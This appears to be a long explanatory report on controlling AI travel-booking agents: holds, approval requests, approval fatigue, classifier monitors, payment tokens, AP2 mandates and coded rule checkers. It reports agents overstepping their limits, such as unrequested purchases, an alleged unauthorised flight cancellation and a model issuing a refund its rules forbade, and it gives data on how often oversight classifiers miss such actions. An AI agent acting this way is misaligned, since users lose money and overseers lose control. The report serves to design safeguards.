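### What a refundable room is worth

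Whether a refundable rate is worth its higher price depends on how likely the user is to cancel. Let N be the price of a non-refundable room, F the price of a refundable one, and p the chance that the user will need to cancel and will do so in time. The refundable room costs less on average if

F × (1 − p) < N

The table applies this to the €390 room in Budapest. It assumes that someone notices every mistake before the cancellation deadline.

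| Reasons to cancel | Chance | Most that free cancellation is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong room or dates | 1% | €3.94 |
| The agent may also book flights for the wrong dates | 2% | €7.96 |
| The couple may also change their plans (5%) | 7% | €29.35 |

If free cancellation costs €20 extra, it pays for itself only when the chance of cancelling is above 4.9%. An agent's 1% error rate would not justify the price on its own, and the chance that the couple will change their plans matters more. Some people will still want to pay the €20 because they could not easily absorb a €390 loss, even an unlikely one. Free cancellation also makes more sense when nobody has measured the agent's error rate, or when the site doesn't accept idempotency keys, which makes a duplicate booking more likely.

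A refundable rate helps only if someone spots the mistake before the cancellation deadline. If people notice only half of the wrong bookings by then, the first figure in the table falls to €1.96. The cheapest improvement may be to schedule the harness to compare every booking with the user's request a few days before the deadline and look for two bookings on the same night.

### Holds and the 24-hour rule

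A temporary hold can be better than a refund because no money moves until someone has checked the booking. Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* describes how this works for flights. The agent looks for an offer that doesn't require instant payment, places an order of type "hold", and pays before the deadline in the order.

Holding a flight may not fix its price. According to Duffel, some airlines guarantee only the seat, while others also guarantee the fare, and the software shows which applies and for how long. If the fare guarantee has expired, the agent must get a new price before paying. On the trip to Vienna, flights held at €640 could cost €700 by the time the agent pays. The final payment can also time out, like any other payment.

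The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* explains that a federal rule requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule, which the department adopted in *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (Federal Register, 2011), covers only reservations made at least a week before departure.

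Airlines can choose whether to offer a free hold or free cancellation. If an airline offers the hold instead of free cancellation, an agent that pays immediately may have no right to a refund. The agent should read the airline's customer service plan before paying. Federal regulations require the airline to follow that plan (eCFR, *Customer Service Plan*).

Southwest's *Customer Service Plan* offers a full refund within 24 hours of booking, but only for an "unchanged" reservation made at least a week before departure. An agent that corrects a wrong date by changing the flight could therefore lose the right to cancel for free. It would be safer to cancel the booking and buy a new one, if seats are still available at a similar price.

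Cathay Pacific's *US DOT 24hrs Rule* covers bookings made in the United States, on any route. So a couple who book the Vienna flights from home in Europe would probably not qualify, although some airlines may offer similar terms voluntarily.

| Method | Extra cost | How long it lasts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable hotel rate | Often a higher price | Until the hotel's deadline | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
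| Temporary hold on a flight | Usually none | Until the payment deadline | The fare rises, or the hold lapses before the agent pays |
| US 24-hour rule | None | 24 hours from booking | The airline offers only a hold, or the flight leaves within a week |

If a flight qualifies for free cancellation, it is worth checking the seller's records within the 24 hours. The harness should check late enough for slow bookings to appear, but early enough to retry a failed cancellation. With Duffel's lag of a couple of hours, checking after about 12 hours would leave time for both.

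## When an agent should ask, and whether asking works

A hold or a free-cancellation period gives someone time to find a mistake after the agent has made the booking. A confirmation step lets them check before the payment, which matters most for purchases that nobody can reverse, such as the €390 room in Budapest. This works only if the agent stops to ask and the person notices what is wrong. The evidence that agents stop is fairly good, but the evidence that people notice mistakes is much worse.

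### Four ways to approve a trip

The user can approve a plan before the agent does anything. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The agent lists its planned steps in plain language, and the user can edit them or ask for changes before pressing "Accept". In the holiday example, this lets the user notice that the Budapest stay starts a day early before the agent books anything. But the plan contains only estimated prices, and the user accepts it before seeing the hotel's cancellation terms or the total at checkout.

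Having the user approve each committing action solves that problem, because they see the real price and terms every time. The holiday would need six approvals. But each request shows only one purchase, so a hotel in Budapest from 14 May would look reasonable even if it conflicted with another booking.

A threshold for asking reduces the number of questions. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before actions that are always irreversible, carries out those that never are without asking, and leaves the rest to a second model. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since it could open a photo or make a payment. For purchases, the threshold should depend on how much money the user could not get back, rather than on price. With a €200 price limit, the agent would ask about the Vienna hotel, which the couple can cancel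 for free, but would buy €180 of non-refundable train tickets without asking. The threshold should also apply to the combined total of purchases, or an agent could make a dozen €45 purchases under a €50 threshold.

The user can also watch the whole run, as Travel Weekly's reporter did with the Southwest flight. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites, such as their bank or email, and the agent paused whenever they became inactive or left the conversation. Watching lets the user stop a wrong click before it leads to a payment, but it takes the most time. If the agent needs half an hour to book the holiday and the user's time is worth €30 an hour, watching costs €15, which is more than the €13.06 that wrong purchases cost on average at a 1% error rate.

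### What companies require

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalising any action with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, though OpenAI considers this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The agent asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and 100.0% of financial transactions. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some financial jobs, including account transfers, and it refused 89.0% of those.

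That is a clear improvement on the agent that bought $31 eggs without asking. But the card doesn't give the number of test cases. If the agent asked in all of 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and if it asked in all of 1,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The model also learned to ask through training, so it could fail to ask in situations unlike the tests.

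Newer models are probably better at this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office tasks, but it gives no figures. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to the 100.0%.

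Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, gives agents much more detailed rules in *Book hotel*. The traveller picks a hotel from the search results, and the agent fetches that hotel's current rates. After the traveller picks a room, the agent requests a preview, which returns the exact total with taxes and fees without booking anything. The agent shows this to the traveller and waits for a clear yes.

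To book, the agent must send back the exact total from the preview, not a price from the search results. If the booking fails for any reason, including a changed total, the agent must get a new preview and ask again. It may not retry or try another room on its own. Switching to a different company budget also requires a new preview and a new yes, even if the room stays the same.

Ramp has similar rules for cancellations. The preview shows the fee, any refund and the deadline with its time zone. The traveller must approve the cancellation after seeing these terms, so an earlier instruction to "cancel it" or a standing permission does not count. These rules would prevent an agent from cancelling a flight while looking up the terms, as Instinct allegedly did. If the terms change before the traveller answers, Ramp's software returns the new terms without cancelling anything.

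The weak point is that the model itself sends the confirmation. Ramp's software can compare totals, but the model determines whether the traveller has said yes, and it can misread an answer or fail to follow an instruction to wait. Sending the traveller's button press straight to the harness would be safer, because the model could not then produce an approval.

### When a question is worth asking

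An agent should ask if the loss that the question is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of interrupting the user:

p × C × d > k

Here p is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, C is what the mistake would cost, d is the chance that the person notices it and stops the purchase, and k is the cost of the interruption. For a non-refundable €400 hotel, with a 2% chance of error and a 70% chance that the person notices, the question is worth

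0.02 × €400 × 0.7 = €5.60

If the user takes two minutes to open, read and answer the message, the interruption costs €1 at €30 an hour, so the agent should ask. The question becomes less useful as the user becomes less attentive.

| Chance that the person notices | Value of asking | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €5.60 | €2.40 |
| 40% | €3.20 | €4.80 |
| 20% | €1.60 | €6.40 |
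| 12.5% | €1.00 | €7.00 |
| 5% | €0.40 | €7.60 |

If the user catches 12.5% of errors, the benefit of asking equals its cost. A user who hardly reads the question also answers faster, and pressing "yes" within five seconds costs only about four cents, so by the formula asking is still worthwhile if the user catches 5%. But nearly all of the €8 expected loss remains, and the user may now believe that someone has checked the booking.

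By the same formula, the agent should ask whenever C is above k / (p × d). This threshold is about €71 with the figures above and €143 for the holiday, where the error rate is 1%. The agent would ask about the flights, the Budapest hotel and the trains, but buy the museum tickets and book the two refundable hotels without asking.

An agent should ask even about a €10 ticket when it has good reason to think a mistake is likely. With an ambiguous date such as 05/12, for example, the chance of a mistake may be one in two. A model can misjudge its own certainty, so the harness should also trigger a question when it detects a warning sign itself, such as a price that has risen since the user agreed to the plan.

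The formula assumes that asking can't make things worse. In fact, people sometimes "correct" a booking that was right. If f is the chance that they do this and H is the resulting loss, the value of asking becomes

p × C × d − (1 − p) × f × H

If the user wrongly changes one in every 100 correct hotel bookings, and each wrong change wastes €400, the €5.60 falls by €3.92 to €1.68. That is still slightly more than the €1 cost of the interruption.

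### Six approvals or one

With a 1% error rate, the expected loss from the holiday's six committing actions is €13.06. The next table compares four ways of asking about them. It assumes that a separate request takes two minutes and a single page with all six bookings takes four minutes. The chances of noticing a mistake are guesses.

| Method | Chance of noticing | Loss avoided | Cost of the user's time | Net benefit |
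|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six requests, all read with care | 70% | €9.14 | €6.00 | €3.14 |
| Six requests, read with less care each time | 70% falling to 20% | €7.16 | €6.00 | €1.16 |
| Requests for the flights, Budapest hotel and trains only | 70% | €8.47 | €3.00 | €5.47 |
| One request for the whole trip | 60% | €7.84 | €2.00 | €5.84 |

The single request works better than six careful ones as long as the user notices at least 39% of the mistakes. These figures also leave out the advantage of seeing every booking on one page, where the user can notice that the Vienna hotel booking ends on 15 May and the Budapest one starts on 14 May, or that the total is above €2,400. Both problems are harder to see across six separate requests, and most of the money has been spent by the time the last one arrives.

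For this to work, the agent has to collect fresh quotes for all six purchases before it asks. If a price changes between the approval and the last payment, the agent should ask again about that booking and show the new total for the trip. If one price in six changes, asking again adds about €1 in the user's time.

### How well people supervise an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested supervision with 248 people and six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one action at a time. One group let it work alone. The others could correct each action, edit the plan, or do both. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old, and worked in a simulation, so nobody's own money was at risk. The table shows how often the task ended with the right result.

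| Task | Agent alone | User checks actions | User edits the plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights, London to Amsterdam | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
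| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Checking the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent had a sound plan but often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. More than three quarters of the people who could have corrected it still ended up with the wrong trip.

With the flights, the agent did best when left alone, although chance could explain that gap. Editing the alarm plan did statistically significant harm, because people changed a correct plan into a wrong one (the f in the longer formula). When an agent is right 98% of the time, a supervisor has a mistake to fix in only 2% of cases and could introduce one in the rest.

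Three of the tasks started with a flawed plan. Between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result, depending on the task and group. A plan from a language model can look plausible and still be wrong, as He and colleagues point out. Participants who helped with the planning reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

Magentic-UI got better results from a different kind of question, in which an agent that was stuck asked a simulated user for help. On 162 general research tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The 51.9% figure overstates the benefit of asking, because in 18% of tasks the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The agent succeeded 42.6%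 of the time when the simulated user was a stronger model with no inside information.

The agent in that test asked for something it lacked. When an agent asks for approval instead, the person has to look for a mistake that is usually not there, which is much duller work. An agent booking travel will probably get a more considered answer if it asks "would you rather leave at 6:00 or pay €40 more to leave at 10:00?" than if it asks "shall I continue?".

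Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought the agent shouldn't need approval to put an item in the basket, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. That fits the formula, since a wrong item in a basket does almost no harm. Four wanted to be able to change something on the spot instead of only approving or rejecting it. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions about vague requests, and two preferred to get all the questions at once.

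People did not always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway. Twelve participants are far too few to estimate how common this is. But d has to include the chance that the user acts on a mistake after noticing it, so a user who spots 70% of mistakes may stop fewer than 70% of them.

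### Approval fatigue

The best recent evidence on approval fatigue comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked permission before it ran commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were safe.

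Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, asking about the €400 hotel would be worth €1.36 at first and €0.40 later.

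The decline suggests fatigue, but testers missed about 83% of the commands even when they were fresh. A booking agent that asks only six times might avoid most of the decline, yet each approval would still offer little protection. People would probably catch more mistakes when spending their own money, because the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a computer command is harder to read than a hotel booking. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

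Many users stop the agent from asking. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is sensible in programming, where people can often restore an earlier version, but interrupting an agent just after it has made a non-refundable payment is too late to get the money back.

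Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This supports asking once about the whole trip, though the study by He and colleagues is a reason for caution. People seem willing to reject a plan they don't like, but are much worse at spotting one that won't work. A couple would quickly object to a 6:00 departure but could easily overlook a hotel booking that starts on the wrong night.

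### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model approve or block actions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence it to approve an action.

In the experiment, this classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their approvals to the classifier would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

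The classifier did less well on subtler cases from real use, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, run before Anthropic's latest improvements, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions.

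In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, the user had approved a similar action earlier, or had made a request that did not clearly cover the action. A booking classifier could make the same mistake by treating approval of one hotel in Vienna as permission to book any hotel on the trip.

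If a classifier caught 83% of mistakes in bookings too, the chance of error on the €400 hotel would fall from 2% to 0.34%. A question to the user would then be worth 95 cents, slightly less than the interruption costs. But commands and bookings go wrong in different ways. Anthropic's classifier does not receive tool results, partly to protect it from malicious text on websites. A booking classifier built the same way could detect a purchase that nobody had asked for, but not that $317 was the price of one night instead of two. To detect the wrong price, it would need the seller's quote as separate, structured data.

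Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a €1,306 set of non-refundable purchases probably warrants the same review. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

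### What a confirmation should show

A request for approval is more useful when it shows the details an agent is most likely to get wrong. A request like "Book the Budapest hotel for €390?" gives the user almost nothing to check.

| Detail | What the user would see for the hotel in Budapest | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, next to the neighbouring bookings | Budapest 14–17 May, Vienna until 15 May | The overlapping night |
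| Names | Both guests, spelled as in their passports | A missing guest or a misspelled name |
| Total with all fees | €390 for two people and three nights, any tax due at the hotel, and the new total for the trip | A nightly price taken for the whole stay, or a trip over the limit |
| Cancellation terms | No refund after booking | A user who expects to be able to cancel |
| Changes from the request | Anything that differs from what the user asked for or last approved | A higher price, a different room or an added extra |

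The harness should fill in these details from the seller's fresh quote and the user's own messages. If the model writes the summary, it will repeat its mistakes. For example, an agent working from the mistaken date of 14 May for the couple's arrival in Budapest will report no change from the request. The harness can show the Vienna and Budapest bookings side by side without having to determine which date is wrong.

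An agent's request for approval should put anything unusual first. If every request looks the same, users learn to press the same button and will hardly notice a fee on the eighth line. The request should also let users make changes, as the participants in Microsoft's study wanted.

Three participants in that study disliked having to approve a plan again when they had just requested the change. Ramp requires this kind of second approval. Both positions make sense, because users may learn nothing new from reviewing a plan they just changed, but a changed booking usually has a new price. For example, moving the Budapest stay to 15–18 May could raise its price from €390 to €430 and change the cancellation terms. A user who asked for the new dates hasn't yet agreed to that price.

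An approval should therefore cover one exact transaction, with a specified seller, room, guests, dates, terms and total. When the user approves, the harness stores these details and compares them with the payment request. If anything differs, the approval no longer applies. Without this check, an agent could get approval for a €390 room, find it sold out, and use the same approval to pay €430 for another.

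The approval should also expire and cover only one purchase. The harness can link it to the idempotency key for that purchase. If the payment times out, the agent can resend the same request without asking again, but cannot use the old approval to buy a second room. The user could also sign the approved details, using the kind of mandate that payment companies are now developing.

### The case against asking often

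People use an agent to save time, and answering its questions reduces the saving. If the holiday would take three hours to book by hand, six approvals of two minutes each would take up only 12 minutes of that. Approving each of the 60 steps would take two hours. The user would also have to stay available the whole time, which may be worse than booking the trip in one sitting.

Too many questions can also make an agent fail. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, where simulated customers can walk out, successful agents struck a better balance between using their tools and following up with the customer. The researchers trained three small models on runs without excessive questioning, and the models' success rates rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Some of that gain must have come from learning the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harm needless questions do.

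Waiting for an answer can cost the user more than the time spent reading the question. Suppose the agent asks about the €640 flights at midnight, the user answers at eight, and there is a 20% chance that the fare rises by €60 in the meantime. The wait costs €12 on average. If the agent has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong flights and the user has a 70% chance of noticing the error, asking saves €4.48 on average, or €9.14 if a wrong flight would also waste the other non-refundable purchases. Both amounts are less than €12, so by the formula the agent should buy the flights without asking.

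These are good arguments against asking at the wrong time or about the wrong things, but they don't justify letting an agent make large purchases without approval. The agent can ask about preferences at the start, while the user is still there, and get approval for the whole trip once it has current prices. It can also keep working while it waits for an answer. According to Tenten, a digital agency, GPT-6 Astra does this in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The model asks about a decision, continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and waits before any choice with serious consequences. A booking agent could compare museum tickets while the user thinks about the flights.

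When the agent has a question at midnight, placing a free hold is better than either waiting or buying. If the airline guarantees the fare until noon, the user can answer at eight at no extra cost. If no answer arrives before the hold expires, the agent should let it lapse. The couple may then pay €60 more for the flights, but a wrong purchase could cost them the full €640. If no hold is available, the user could approve a specific flight in advance, up to perhaps €660.

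## Limits the agent cannot change, and who pays for mistakes

A user who approves a flight in advance for up to €660 needs some assurance that the agent won't pay €700. If the limit is only a sentence in the model's input, context compaction can remove it, and the model can ignore it even when it is still there. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tau-bench's simulated shop, where refunds could go only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions contained the rule.

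An enforced limit is one that ordinary software checks before each payment. If the limit is 660 and the payment is 700, the software refuses it, whatever the model has written. The harness, the card company or the seller can run this check. The harness has the most information, including the travel dates, but its check works only if every payment passes through it. An agent that finds a card saved in the user's airline account could pay without triggering the check. A card company's limit applies wherever the agent uses the card, but the company learns little about the purchase beyond the amount, currency, seller and time.

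### Single-use cards and restricted tokens

A single-use card is a card number that a bank or payment company creates for one purchase. For the flights, the harness could request a number that works only at one airline, for at most €660, during the next hour. The agent enters the number at checkout, and the airline sends the amount and its identity to the bank. The bank's software compares both with the limits and approves or declines the payment. The number stops working after one approved payment. The model never receives the user's real card number, so it can't use that number elsewhere. A restricted payment token works much the same way, but software usually passes it directly to the seller.

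Limits on separate purchases can also cap total spending. If the harness sets each token 10% above the quoted price, the six tokens for the €2,176 holiday add up to about €2,394, so the agent can't spend more than €2,400 through them even if every price rises. But the flights' token would allow €704, so the airline could still add €54 of travel insurance that nobody asked for.

These limits are harder to set for hotel bookings. Many hotels charge for a refundable room only around the time of arrival, so a token that expired after an hour would fail when the hotel tried to charge it weeks later, and the guests could lose the room. Staff at some front desks ask to see the card used for the booking. A limit in euros can also block a correct payment in Hungarian forints if the exchange rate moves.

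### What the user signs under Google's protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, gives sellers and card companies more to check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. AP2 uses mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The seller uses a checkout mandate to check what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the payment use a payment mandate to check how much it may spend and from which card.

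AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes purchases with the user present and purchases without. If the user is present, buying the €390 room in Budapest works like this:

| Step | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hotel signs a copy of the basket, including the room, dates and price | Someone changes the offer later |
| 2 | A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model, shows the basket to the user | The model describes the offer wrongly |
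| 3 | The user approves and signs both mandates, which contain a digital fingerprint of the basket | The agent uses the approval for a different basket |
| 4 | The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for the purchase | The agent has no authority to pay |
| 5 | The hotel checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its own basket | The agent orders something else |
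| 6 | The hotel and the payment processor return signed receipts | The parties later disagree about what happened |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the basket's contents. Changing a single date produces a different code, so the hotel would reject the mandate.

If the user will be away, they sign a set of limits in advance. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms this with a biometric check or similar. The signed limits identify the agent's cryptographic key, so other agents can't use those limits. Once the agent finds a suitable room, it signs the purchase itself and sends the hotel both the signed limits and the signed purchase. The hotel must then use ordinary code to check the purchase against every limit it has received, and refuse if any check fails.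 If the hotel is unsure what the user wants, it can require them to come back and confirm.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the seller, the card, the amount of a payment and the total budget for several payments. A hotel cannot enforce the €2,400 limit on its own because it has no information about the flights. The payment companies would have to keep the running total.

AP2 also bars an agent from presenting further signed limits until it receives a rejection of its previous attempt. After a timeout the agent has no rejection, so it must wait. This helps prevent a duplicate booking but may leave the couple without a room. An idempotency key would let the agent repeat the request safely.

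The main weakness of mandates is that the agent prepares them. If the model wrongly enters 14 May as the arrival date in Budapest and the couple sign without noticing, the hotel will check the purchase against 14 May and accept it. The couple may then be worse off than with no mandate, because the hotel holds signed evidence that they authorised that date. The harness, not the model, should fill in the dates, as with any request for approval.

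### Five mistakes on the Vienna trip

The next table shows how each kind of limit would affect mistakes from earlier in the holiday example, assuming the agent has no other way to pay.

| Mistake | One card with a €2,400 cap | A single-use token for each planned purchase | Signed limits that the seller and card company check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip costs €86 too much | Declines the last charge | Declines charges that have no token | Reject the last charge if the card company tracks the total |
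| The Budapest hotel booking starts on 14 May, for €390 | Approves it | Approves it | Reject it only if they include the correct date |
| The agent pays for the Budapest room twice | Approves both payments, then declines the trains | Declines the second payment | Reject the second payment unless they allow repeats |
| The agent buys €54 of unrequested insurance | Approves it | Approves it if the airline adds it to the flights and the token has room | Reject it if they specify the allowed items |
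| The agent cancels the flights | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Because of the cap, the bank declines the hotels' €96 tax charge, but the couple still owe the money. If they pay at the front desk with another card, they have the same €86 overrun as they would without the cap.

The cap also doesn't prevent the duplicate room booking. After paying for the flights, the Vienna hotel, the Budapest hotel twice and the Prague hotel, the agent has spent €2,290. The bank has approved the unneeded second room, but it then declines the €180 train tickets the couple need because they would exceed the cap.

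A hotel booking for the wrong dates at the right price passes both kinds of card limit because the bank does not check dates. AP2 lets developers define new limits, so a travel company could add one for dates, but sellers would have to support it. The cancellation passes every check because the agent makes no payment, so the harness needs a separate rule for cancelling.

### Visa, Mastercard and Stripe

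Stripe, a payment processor, offers shared payment tokens that each work with one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. The seller charges the token without receiving the card number. Like a single-use card, the token suits a single purchase better than a trip with several bookings under one budget. Stripe and OpenAI developed a checkout standard for agents, which OpenAI used to sell products inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, Skift reported that OpenAI was moving away from these sales because too few users bought anything.

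Mastercard registers agents and gives them their own tokens, so a bank can recognise a purchase by an agent. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what the user approved. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 coordinates permission and Verifiable Intent supplies the evidence. A bank could check that evidence without relying on the AI company's private logs. Each party receives only the details it needs, so the bank may not learn which room the couple chose.

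Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets sellers distinguish approved agents from unwanted bots. An approved agent signs its requests to a seller's website. The signature identifies the agent but does not show that the user wants the particular hotel it is booking. Visa combines the signature with tokens and spending limits that the cardholder sets.

### Whether a record can prevent a purchase

In August 2026, Fortune published an objection by Luitel (2026) under a headline saying that Google can track an agent's spending but is "no help" with unapproved purchases. Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The AI company has a record of the instruction, the shop has one of the order, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

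The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays in the AI company's system. Luitel proposes sending it with the request. The AI company would turn the instruction into a structured rule, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchases", and the user would approve it. The company would then sign the rule and attach a reference number that every company involved keeps in its records. At checkout, the shop would check the rule and refuse the sale.

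Google's specification addresses part of this objection. A seller that follows AP2 must have a valid checkout mandate before completing a sale, and must check every limit in that mandate. In the shirt example, the user never signed permission to buy, so the shop should refuse the sale. The headline is therefore too harsh on AP2, and Luitel writes in the article that the protocol meets some of the requirements.

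The objection still holds when a seller accepts both mandates and ordinary card payments, because an agent with a saved card can use the normal checkout, which doesn't require a mandate. For now, the most reliable way to prevent an agent from buying something during a search is to give it no means of paying, as with the Manchester catering order.

AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss in a dispute, how long companies must keep the records, or how a user can obtain them. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify a user's permission. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Luitel points out that even this bill would not expressly require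 a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

### Rules that code checks before every action

Payment limits cover only payments. Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that can apply a rule to any tool call, including a cancellation. Developers write rules about the order of actions and the facts that must hold. For the holiday, one rule might be:

pay for hotel with check-in date d → only if the previous hotel's confirmation has check-out date d

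When the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and results. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then tests whether the extended record follows the rules. If it doesn't, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model write another. Under the hotel rule, Agent-C would block the payment for 14 May because the Vienna confirmation has a check-out date of 15 May.

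The researchers tested Agent-C on tau-bench's airline and shop tasks. The last column counts tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Agent | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, since Agent-C doesn't run a call that breaks one of its rules. It shows only that the agents followed the researchers' written rules. Both agents still failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so an agent can obey every rule and still fail. The rules also increased the number of completed tasks, which is more surprising. A blocked call gives the model another chance, and the rule steers it towards the step it skipped, such as checking the customer's identity.

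Other safeguards reduced task completion much more. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% within the rules with no safeguard, 53.3% with Agent-C, and only 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to check the agent. Across the open-weight models, agents followed the rules less often with DynaGuard (73.8% of the time) than with AgentSpec, an earlier system of coded rules (82.3%), but more often than with no safeguard (37.8%). The low completion rate suggests that DynaGuard often interfered with legitimate work, though the figure doesn't show how many correct actions it blocked.

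Exact rules can also block legitimate actions. The hotel rule above would reject a correct booking if the couple took an overnight train from Vienna and arrived in Budapest a day after checking out. How much this matters depends on what the agent does next. Suppose 1% of bookings for the €390 room are wrong, and the rule stops 90% of those but also blocks 5% of correct bookings. Stopping the wrong bookings saves an average of €3.51 per booking. If the agent asks the user whenever the rule blocks a booking, at a cost of €1 in time, the false alarms cost about 5 cents per booking. If it gives up and the user spends three hours booking the trip by hand, the false alarms cost €4.46 per booking, which is more than the rule saves.

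Someone also has to write the rules. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate written policies into Agent-C's format, but a model can make mistakes. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find them. A model turns a written manual into a list of checks and, separately, into a description of which actions the manual permits. A solver then looks for sequences of actions that one version allows and the other forbids, and the system repairs the disagreement or passes it to a person. The researchers used this method to create 285 test tasks in six subject areas from written manuals, some of them 50 pages or longer. MANTRA tests agents and does not block their actions, but the same comparison could help a travel company check its payment rules before using them.

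### American Express's promise

No limit will stop every mistake, so someone will have to pay for the ones that get through. In March 2026, Skift wrote that the travel industry had not yet settled who should pay.

In April 2026, American Express promised to protect cardholders from mistaken purchases by agents registered with the company (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* describes the protection as covering eligible purchases that the cardholder authorised but did not intend. In its example, a cardholder asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and the agent books one next to a busy street, so the payment is valid even though the room is not what the cardholder requested.

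Cardholders must enrol and confirm their identity to use such an agent. They can set spending limits and preferred sellers in the American Express app, and the company keeps a structured record of what they want. An agent like Instinct that types a saved card number into a website would presumably not qualify unless its developer had registered it.

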